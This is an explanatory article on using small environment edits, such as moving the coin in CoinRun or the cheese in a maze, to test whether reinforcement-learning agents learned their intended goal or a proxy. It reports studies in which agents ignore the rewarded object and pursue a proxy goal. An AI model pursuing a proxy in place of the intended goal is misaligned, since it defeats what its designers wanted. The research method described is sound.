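# Small environment edits as tests of what an agent learned

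## Why good scores do not show what an agent learned

A small environment edit changes one meaningful feature of an artificial agent's setting, such as the position of a reward or the lock on a door. Researchers make these edits to find out what the agent learned in training. An agent may score well because it learned the task its designers intended, or because it learned something else that brought the same reward in every situation it met. The two cases look alike until someone changes the situation. Much of the work concerns game-playing programs, and researchers now also apply the method to language models that act through tools. The reasoning behind the method is older than both kinds of system and comes partly from experiments on rats.

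### Agents, rewards and levels

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training a system to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes it as a loop in which an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, which today is usually a neural network. A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of those numbers, and a policy that reaches the highest possible expected sum is optimal.

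An episode is one run from a starting position to an end. The return is the total reward from an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A level is one instance of the environment, such as a single maze with its own walls, start and exit. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define a goal as a reward function and keep it separate from the environment, so they can ask how agents with different goals would behave in the same maze.

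In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it, and they point out that several goals may fit the same behaviour.

### A corridor with a coin

For example, an agent might train in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 1 to 10 from left to right. It can take up to twelve steps, each to the left or right. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it enters the cell with the coin, and each step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9. The agent's starting cell varies from 3 to 7 across the training levels, but the coin is always in cell 10.

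An agent that starts in cell 4 and goes to the coin reaches it on its sixth step, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. An agent that ignores the coin and always goes right gets the same return, because it also reaches the coin on its sixth step. The two returns are equal from every other starting cell too, so ten thousand more training levels of this sort would not include one where they differ.

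Two edits to the level that starts in cell 4 give the following results.

| Position of the coin | Return from going to the coin | Return from going right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 10 (training) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Cell 8 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Cell 2 | 0.90 | 0 |

Moving the coin to cell 8 does not separate the explanations by score, because an agent heading for the right-hand end passes through that cell anyway. If the coin is to the left of the start, the explanations predict different first steps.

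Here the coin is the intended goal, the one the designers wanted the agent to pursue. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, a different goal that earned the same reward in training. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct action in training but isn't what makes it correct, such as the direction "right" in the corridor. An agent can use a shortcut without pursuing any proxy goal. If the corridor has a bend, an agent that only presses "right" will walk into the wall, while an agent that competently heads for the far end will go round the bend and still miss a coin left behind it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw the same distinction between shortcut policies and shortcut reward functions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed the problem in a video game whose coin always lay at the right-hand end during training.

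A few exceptions among the training levels may not fix the problem. Suppose one level in a hundred had the coin to the left of the start. Always going right would then lower the average return by at most 0.01, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could stop with that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of training levels that penalise the proxy goal is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, then some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere counts as good enough. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. According to Shah and colleagues, the likelihood depends on the built-in biases of the network and its training method, and on chance events such as which random numbers the network starts with.

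### What makes an edit minimal, and what makes it diagnostic

A minimal edit changes one task-relevant feature of an environment, such as where the coin is or whether the door needs a key, and holds everything else fixed. The edit may change many pixels or very few.

Unlike moving the coin, adding random noise to the image of the corridor changes neither the coin's position nor the right action, so the result measures how well the agent tolerates a degraded image. The noise gives no reason to expect an agent that seeks the coin to act differently from one that just goes right.

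An adversarial attacker searches for a change, often too small for a person to notice, that flips the system's decision while the correct answer stays the same. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) call such examples "almost the methodological opposite" of the edits they recommend. Those edits change the correct answer, and experts write them without consulting any particular model's mistakes.

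A wholly new task changes too much at once. If the corridor becomes a forest with rivers and the agent fails, the cause could be the coin, the trees, the water or an inability to move around in the new surroundings. A minimal edit leaves fewer possible causes for a failure.

Not every minimal edit is informative, as the coin in cell 8 has already shown. A diagnostic edit is one on which two explanations of the agent's behaviour predict different actions. Write R for the intended goal, R′ for the proxy goal, and Π\*(R, θ) for the set of policies that are optimal for goal R on level θ. An edit that produces the level θ′ is diagnostic between R and R′ when

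Π\*(R, θ) = Π\*(R′, θ) for every training level θ, and

Π\*(R, θ′) ≠ Π\*(R′, θ′) for the edited level θ′.

The two sets of optimal policies can satisfy the inequality and still overlap. With the coin in cell 8, an agent seeking the coin may stop there, but an agent seeking the right-hand end must continue to cell 10. Every optimal policy for reaching the right-hand end is also optimal for reaching the coin, so an agent that walks to cell 10 could have either goal. The best edits leave no overlap, as when the coin is in cell 2 and no policy is optimal for both goals.

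Abdel Sadek and colleagues build this asymmetry into their definitions. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if at least one such policy falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. Their example is a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They are concerned with training, where a mouse that takes an optimal route to the corner of a non-distinguishing level earns as much reward as one that takes an optimal route to the cheese. Because the rewards are equal, a tester can't tell from the score on that level which goal the mouse learned.

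### Why a fixed set of levels cannot identify a goal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined why behaviour in a single environment never uniquely determines the reward function, even when the observer sees the agent's whole policy and the agent acts optimally.

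Some of the uncertainty about an agent's reward function is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes no decision in any environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states give the agent the same incentives as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A reward function that gives the same reward in every state also fits any behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment removes it.

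They call the rest experimental unidentifiability. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid of squares always takes a shortest path to a square x. Either only x carries a reward, or a second square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Watching the agent in that grid can't show which is true. But after the walls are moved, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that y has value and gives some idea of how much.

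With complete freedom to design environments, the observer can recover the reward function to any desired precision, up to the harmless choice of units. Amin and Singh prove this with a procedure in two stages:

- The observer pairs off the states and lets the agent, in each pair, either stay where it is or move to the other. Its choice reveals which of the two it values at least as much. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar knockout finds the worst.
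- The observer then offers the agent, in each remaining state, a choice between staying put and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds over successive environments closes in on the value of every state at the same time.

The number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a precision of ε. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, that is about 20 environments.

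Experimenters can rarely rearrange a world so freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With any single maze, the observer's best estimate of the rewards was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many remaining reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes. Drawing mazes at random also reduced the error a good deal, but the better of two random methods only got it down to 0.97 after the same number.

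The puzzle is slightly different for a trained agent, because its designers know which reward function they used but not which one describes the agent's behaviour outside training. Langosco and colleagues connect the two cases, noting that when features of the environment go together with reward throughout training, the training record leaves the same kind of ambiguity as a single maze.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the mathematical guarantee assumes an agent that sees everything relevant, maximises its reward perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer who can design those environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. They also warn that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than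 the agent's goals. However, most experiments with small edits are meant to decide between two or three named explanations, not to recover an entire reward function, and a single well-chosen level can help considerably with that.

### Earlier versions of the method

Psychologists argued over the same ambiguity in the 1940s. A rat that finds food in a maze may have learned to turn right or to go to a particular place. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested these explanations in 1946 with a plus-shaped maze. They started rats from two opposite arms throughout training, as Goodman (2021) recounts in *Place vs. Response Learning*. One group always found food in the same place, so the correct turn depended on the starting arm. For the other group, the food moved with the starting arm so that the same turn always led to it. All the rats in the first group learned to make ten errorless runs in a row,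 but only three of the eight in the second did so within 72 trials, according to Whyte (2009) in *An Assessment of Response, Direction, and Place Learning by Rats*.

That comparison measured which task was easier to learn, so it could not show what a rat learns from training that fits both explanations. Soon afterwards, Blodgett and McCutchan tested this by training rats to run from one arm to food in one place, then moving the only landmark, a reflective disc, to the other side of the room. Most of the rats kept making the same turn. Later experimenters left the room unchanged and started the rat from the opposite arm, so that the same turn led away from where the food had been. This later test is the closest precedent for moving the coin to the other side of the start.

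A diagnostic edit describes an agent at one stage of its training. Packard's *Place Versus Response Learning Revisited in the Brain* describes an experiment in which most untreated rats went to the old place when tested after a week of training, but most made the old turn when tested again after another week. An edit can also fail to rule out an explanation that nobody has considered. Whyte relates that Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews found such an explanation in 1949 for the rats that seemed to have learned a place in Tolman's maze. Those rats always headed the same way from the junction, so they could equally have learned a compass direction. When the experimenters moved the whole maze around the room to separate the two explanations, rats that had to rely on place alone made more errors than any other group.

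In language processing, Gardner and colleagues gave the idea its modern form as the contrast set, a small group of edited versions of one test example. They trace the principle to the linguist's minimal pair, two words that differ in a single sound and in meaning. One of their edits changes "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that the last phrase modifies "demanded" instead of "talks". They tested a program that analyses grammar, and it got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. They concluded that it mostly relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase's content.

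The researchers made contrast sets of edited examples for ten existing datasets, and the systems they tested did worse on all of them. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. To check that the edited examples were not simply harder, the researchers took the tests themselves on four of the other datasets, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. They caution that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that a system does not follow the correct rule around that example, but a pass does not confirm that it does, because nobody can write out every edit that might expose an error.

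## Procedurally generated and held-out levels

Experts write contrast sets by hand, which limits how many edited examples they can make. But many games used in research come with a program that builds levels automatically, a technique called procedural generation. Researchers train an agent on some of these levels and test it on others, called held-out levels. This is now the standard way to check whether a game-playing agent learned more than how to play its training levels. However, a new level usually differs from the training levels in many ways at once, and it shares whatever features all the generator's levels have in common.

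### From a seed to a level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for testing how well agents generalize to new levels. The player's character starts at the far left and earns its only reward by reaching a single coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact.

Each level starts from a seed, a whole number that sets off a random-number generator. The numbers that follow look random, but the same seed always gives the same numbers in the same order. The program uses them to build the level roughly as follows:

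1. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, each equally likely.
2. It picks the number of sections, with the difficulty affecting the choice.
3. It picks the length and height of each section.
4. It adds obstacles, with the difficulty affecting how often they appear.
5. It puts the character at the left end and the coin at the right end.

Two neighbouring seeds can give levels that differ in everything the first four steps decide. The last step works the same way for every seed. CoinRun has 2³² seeds, or about 4.3 billion.

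Researchers draw a fixed list of seeds, perhaps 500, and start each training episode on a level generated from one of them. They draw test seeds from the full range, so a test level is very unlikely to repeat a training level. The agent gets no further training on the test levels.

The generalisation gap is the average training score minus the average held-out score. Suppose a coin is worth 10 points, and an agent collects it on 19 of 20 training levels and 16 of 20 held-out levels. Its average scores are 9.5 and 8.0, so the gap is 1.5 points.

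That figure is hard to compare with the gap in a game where a good score is 40. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) therefore rescales each score R to (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min). For CoinRun, R_min is 5 and R_max is 10, so the scores in the example become 0.9 and 0.6, a gap of 0.3.

### How the gap shrank

In the CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new random level in every episode, about two million in all. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets. They compared two networks across these sets, and the table shows the percentage of levels the deeper one solved. The gaps were calculated before rounding.

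| Training levels | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| A new level every episode | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The training score hardly changes from row to row, so it doesn't show that the agent trained on 100 levels fails on a third of new ones. The number of training levels needed to close the gap also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was still about 12 points with 16,000 training levels and disappeared only at 128,000.

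A smaller gap doesn't always mean a better agent. After training on 16,000 levels, the shallower network had a gap of only 1.7 points and solved 87.6% of the held-out levels. The deeper network solved more of them after training on 2,000 levels, despite its larger gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend judging agents mainly by their test scores and using the gap as a supplement, for instance when someone needs assurance that an agent won't perform much worse after training than during it.

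In 2019, Cobbe and colleagues extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of 16 games that includes a revised CoinRun. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on held-out levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Because such large experiments require a lot of computation, the researchers recommended a standard test with 500 training levels, or 200 in the games' easy mode. They chose 500 because agents are only beginning to generalise at about that number, which leaves room to measure improvement.

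These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small networks trained from scratch on one game at a time, but researchers still use the games and the method. A 2020 competition tested entries on four hidden games, not just new levels, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that leading training algorithms still left significant gaps in all 16 Procgen games. In *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), researchers trained CoinRun agents on only 20 levels each and tested them on 500 new ones. They also trained agents on one level of a grid game and tested them on 1,000 others. They used only one training level because using several would have made the agents' test scores too similar for their study.

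### What held-out levels detect

Held-out levels are good at exposing memorised action sequences. In Procgen, the same actions from the same start always have the same result, so an agent can succeed by recognising a level and repeating the moves that worked there, such as running for twelve steps and then jumping. On a new level, the same moves may take it into a pit.

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next only after completing the one before. This setup roughly copied how researchers had long trained and tested agents on Atari games. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers tested them on levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

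Adding randomness to a game does not reliably replace new levels. The CoinRun study cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues, who found that agents could memorise individual mazes even with random starting conditions or when sometimes forced to repeat their last action. In CoinRun, random actions during training improved scores on held-out levels more than several standard methods of preventing memorisation did, but the researchers expected the benefit to vary a good deal from game to game.

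### What held-out levels miss

The agent that trained on two million CoinRun levels solved 98.3% of new ones, so it was not relying on memorised levels. But its score does not show whether it was heading for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level. As in the corridor, the two always coincide, so testing on all 4.3 billion levels would not separate them. Langosco and colleagues later separated them by moving the coin, and found that randomising its position in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it.

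The Procgen scoring suggests how much an agent can gain from such a regularity. Cobbe and colleagues set R_min, the score that counts as zero after rescaling, by training agents with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun R_min is 5 out of a possible 10, which means a blind agent collects the coin on about half the levels, presumably by running and jumping to the right. A policy with no information about where the coin is can therefore earn a fair score on held-out levels, though this doesn't show that agents with a visible screen ignore the coin.

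Other Procgen games have similar regularities. In Ninja, the mushroom that earns the reward is at the end of the level, and in Leaper, the player always crosses the roads before the river. Jumper has a compass that shows the direction and distance to a carrot. An agent could follow the compass and never learn to recognise the carrot, and new levels would not reveal this because they all have the compass.

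More variety in the generator can remove this kind of ambiguity. The 2018 study also included CoinRun-Platforms, a harder version of the game that scatters several coins at random across platforms. An agent that only ran to the right would miss many of them, so ordinary held-out levels would be enough to expose it.

### New seeds and new parameter values

Kirk and colleagues offer a way to describe these differences precisely. They treat a game as a contextual Markov decision process, which is a collection of related environments. A context, c, selects one environment from the collection and stays the same throughout an episode. It can affect where things start, how actions work, what the agent sees and what earns reward, but not which actions are available. If M is the whole collection and M_c is the environment with context c, the expected return of a policy π is

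R(π, M) = E[R(π, M_c)], averaged over contexts drawn from a distribution p(c).

The generalisation gap then becomes

GenGap(π) = R(π, M restricted to C_train) − R(π, M restricted to C_test),

where C_train and C_test are the sets of contexts for training and testing.

In Procgen the context is the seed. Seeds have no useful order, so a researcher can't use them to request a level that matches seed 12 except for the coin's position. As Kirk and colleagues observe, the main choice left is how many seeds to train on. To measure the effect of one feature, a researcher would have to label the finished levels or find the setting that controls it in the generator's code.

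In other environments, the context is a list of parameters that the researcher can set directly. For the corridor, the context would be the agent's starting cell and the coin's cell. Changing it from (4, 10) to (4, 2) makes the diagnostic edit described earlier. No new seed could produce this edit if the generator always put the coin in cell 10.

New parameter values can be closer to or farther from those seen in training. In an example from the survey, an agent trains in a simulated world with two parameters, friction and gravity. Either one can vary from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1.

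| Friction and gravity in the test | Relation to training | Name of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | Both values occurred together | Interpolation |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Both values occurred, but never together | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 1.1 and 1.5 | Neither value occurred | Extrapolation |

Unfamiliar combinations of familiar values are especially useful for testing what an agent learned, because they can separate features that always changed together in training. Extrapolation is harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard training to produce correct behaviour at values the agent has never met, so a failure there could reflect a lack of ability rather than a mistaken goal.

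Kirk and colleagues found that 21 of the 55 environments they surveyed used seeds for at least part of their variation, and that none varied only the reward. They recommend combining a generator with direct controls, as in MiniHack, a toolkit based on the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers can specify as much of a MiniHack level as they wish and let the generator fill in the rest.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) also uses the framework, with contexts that change physical properties such as gravity and friction but keep the reward function fixed. Such tests can show whether an agent copes with altered physics. They are less suited to detecting a proxy goal, unless the new physics also makes the proxy and the intended goal require different actions.

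### Hidden games for language-model agents

Designers of tests for language models also hold material back. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The blogger ddxgz writes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that there are 135 games, divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets. ARC Prize says the hidden set prevents agents from memorising the games.

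The score depends on whether an agent finishes and how many actions it takes. For comparison, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in spring 2026. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

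These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines the foundation's figures with the standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026) reports for the three newer models in *ARC Prize 2026*.

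| Model | Standard harness | Highest reported score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for the earlier GPT-5.6, whose score tripled once the company retained its reasoning and condensed long histories. A low score on hidden games may therefore mean that the agent lost track of what it had discovered rather than that it couldn't work out the rules.

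High scores on hidden games are strong evidence that these agents can learn unfamiliar rules and goals as they play. But ARC-AGI-3 was not designed to distinguish between two explanations of what an agent is pursuing, and its hidden games share features with its public ones. ARC Prize notes that the games have a tightly bounded format, with deterministic rules and fixed goals. An agent that relied on one of those shared features could do well on every hidden game, much as an agent that always runs to the right can do well on every new level of CoinRun.

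## Moving the rewarded object

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) presented the first published experiment that moved the coin in CoinRun to test whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level. The 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues is a later version of the same work with more tests.

### The CoinRun experiment

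The researchers trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the far right. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random position that the agent could reach. The rest of the game stayed the same.

The agent generally ignored the coin. It still dodged enemies and obstacles, and it sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but it often missed it and went on to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They called it a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end. The 2022 version renamed the second kind goal misgeneralization.

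Shah and colleagues got the same result with a different training algorithm and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many. They trained agents from ten random starting points and tested each on 1,000 episodes. Randomly selected recordings on the web page *coinrun videos* show one of these agents avoiding monsters, reaching the end and staying there, unrewarded, until time runs out.

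### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it quite often, because a randomly placed coin is always between the character's starting point and the right-hand end, like the coin in cell 8 of the corridor. A CoinRun level also has height, so an agent running right may pass over or under the coin, but on many levels the agent will hit it.

The experimenter needs to know how many coins the agent would collect without trying. One way to find out is to make the coin invisible. An agent pursuing the coin should then collect it much less often. Shah and colleagues did this in the test levels, and their agent earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. They concluded that it was hitting coins by chance on its way to the end. This is a good control because the same agent plays both versions, with the same skill at staying alive.

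A baseline that uses a different agent is harder to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

With that many levels, a difference of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the trained agent was pursuing the coin. Suppose the baseline agent survived as far as the coin in 75% of levels and touched it in 74% of those, for a score of 55.5%. If the trained agent survived that far in 80% of levels and was no more likely to touch the coin once there, it would score 59.2%. Armstrong and colleagues also thought it plausible that their agent was simply better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

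The agent's behavior after it had passed a coin settled the question. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it. An agent seeking the coin would have turned back. As with the coin in cell 2 of the corridor, the two goals lead to different actions here, so this behavior reveals more about the agent than its average score does.

The scores also depend on which baseline researchers use. Armstrong and colleagues note that their result looks quite different from the 2022 paper's, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the two teams had used different baselines.

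### Moving right or going to the wall

If the agent is not pursuing the coin, it could be going to the wall at the end of the level, or it could just be moving right until something stops it. In an ordinary level, the wall stops it in both cases. Langosco and colleagues separated these explanations by changing the end wall so that the agent could walk through it.

| What the agent learned | When it has passed the coin | When it can walk through the end wall |
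|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Turns back | Goes wherever the coin is |
| Go to the wall | Continues to the wall | Stops at the wall or returns to it |
| Move right | Continues to the wall | Passes through and keeps going |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, so the true rate of exceptions is unlikely to be more than about 3%. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall might have overshot it at first, since every earlier wall had stopped it, but it should then have come back.

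The researchers also examined the network's critic. They had used an actor-critic method, which trains two outputs of the network together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses that estimate to evaluate the actor's choices. The agent does not use the critic when it acts, so the actor's choices can conflict with the critic's estimates.

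Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned to value by comparing its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the estimates. Those maps were harder to interpret. They highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, so the coin may still have had some effect.

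In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor walked past that spot. So the critic had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had learned to move right instead of going to the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's rule "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an agent could misgeneralize in this way even if its critic had learned the correct values. Reading a network's value estimates therefore can't replace editing the level and watching what the agent does.

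### Cheese in the corner of a maze

Koch and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner as before. This is a clearer case of a proxy goal than CoinRun, because the agent had to find a different route to the corner in each new maze and could not just keep pressing "up" and "right".

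The researchers then varied the position of the cheese during training. They trained a series of networks, confining the cheese to the corner square for the first, to the top-right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) later examined these networks and found that the first two did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. The networks trained on larger regions pursued it there at least some of the time.

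### A network that sometimes goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues concentrated on the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares, which make up 4% of a full-sized 25×25 grid. In new mazes, this network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went towards the corner, and in a few cases went to neither. The researchers wanted to know whether features of the maze could predict its choice.

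The researchers ran the network once in each of 10,000 mazes. Every maze has exactly one shortest route between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner usually share a stretch and then divide at a square where the agent must choose between them, which the researchers called the decision square. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes where the cheese was in the region used for training, which left 5,239. This selection largely avoids the problem of accidental collection in CoinRun, because an agent on its way to the corner has to leave its route to get the cheese.

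The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it would be wrong to say that it had simply learned to go to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model did better, with an accuracy of 82.4%, using three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
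- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The network was less likely to go to the cheese as each of these distances grew. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most to the predictions. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The predictions were still wrong for more than one maze in six, so these measurements account for only part of the network's behaviour.

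Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. But an agent with a single goal that gave some value to both the cheese and the corner would also choose the cheese when it was close and the corner when it wasn't. The agent in Amin and Singh's grid behaved similarly, visiting the second square only when the first was far away.

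The third measurement is the best evidence against that simpler account. An agent that weighed two rewards efficiently would take into account how many steps away the cheese was, and the straight-line distance would make no additional difference. The network seemed to respond to both, as if seeing the cheese nearby made it more likely to go there. But the researchers were more confident about the effect of steps than of straight-line distance, and the two are closely correlated across mazes.

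About halfway through the network, the researchers also found 11 of 128 channels whose activity followed the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The network's preferred action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

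Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in one of these channels, was often enough to send the agent to a place with no cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

These results indicate that even when the agent passed the cheese by, the network had information about where the cheese was and could act on it, but something else had more influence in that maze. A tester who tried only a few mazes could easily have concluded that the agent always wanted the cheese, or that it never did. To describe an agent like this one, a tester has to move the object to many positions and record how the response changes with distance.

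### Training with more varied positions

The most direct remedy is to move the object during training too. Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. Agents trained at 2% missed the coin and ran to the end about a third as often as agents trained at 0%, and this failure became rarer still as the percentage rose. Failures of capability became somewhat more common, however, so counting only the runs that missed the coin and reached the end would overstate the improvement.

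Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. The coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it could be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. It was therefore short of the end in about two-thirds of the training levels, where running to the end was no longer the same as going to the coin.

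Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of levels in their mouse maze that had the cheese away from the corner. With ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner until that share reached about 10%, five times the share that had made a large difference in CoinRun. The two studies used different games, networks and training methods, so neither figure is a safe rule for a new environment.

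Limiting how far the cheese moved also gave a different result from CoinRun. When the cheese was away from the corner in only some training levels, and always within a small region nearby, ordinary training produced agents that did poorly with cheese elsewhere in the maze. Making the region larger did not solve the problem. In CoinRun, by contrast, Shah and colleagues drew every training level from the wider range, so their agents encountered displaced coins throughout training.

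Longer training can partly make up for rare examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a related maze in which the proxy goal was a dish that usually held the cheese. When one level in a thousand separated the dish from the cheese, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, agents given 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did worse than agents trained for 200 million steps with better ways of choosing levels.

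Those better ways rely on regret, which is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't. A program that keeps the levels with the highest regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them therefore shows it displaced cheese far more often than the level generator does. With these methods, agents learned to find the cheese when only 1% of the generated levels had it away from the corner, and some versions succeeded with an even smaller share.

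One of the methods, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it keeps, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, none of its edits could move the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that could, ACCEL prevented the problem, even though the generator never produced a level with the cheese outside the corner. The researchers did not specify that the corner was the proxy goal, but they still had to include moving the cheese among the possible edits.

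Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their agents by placing the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze. Agents from the more advanced methods, or from training with more displaced cheese, generally succeeded in more of the positions. But maps of the results also showed particular squares where an agent failed to get the cheese. An average score over random levels would not show where these squares were.

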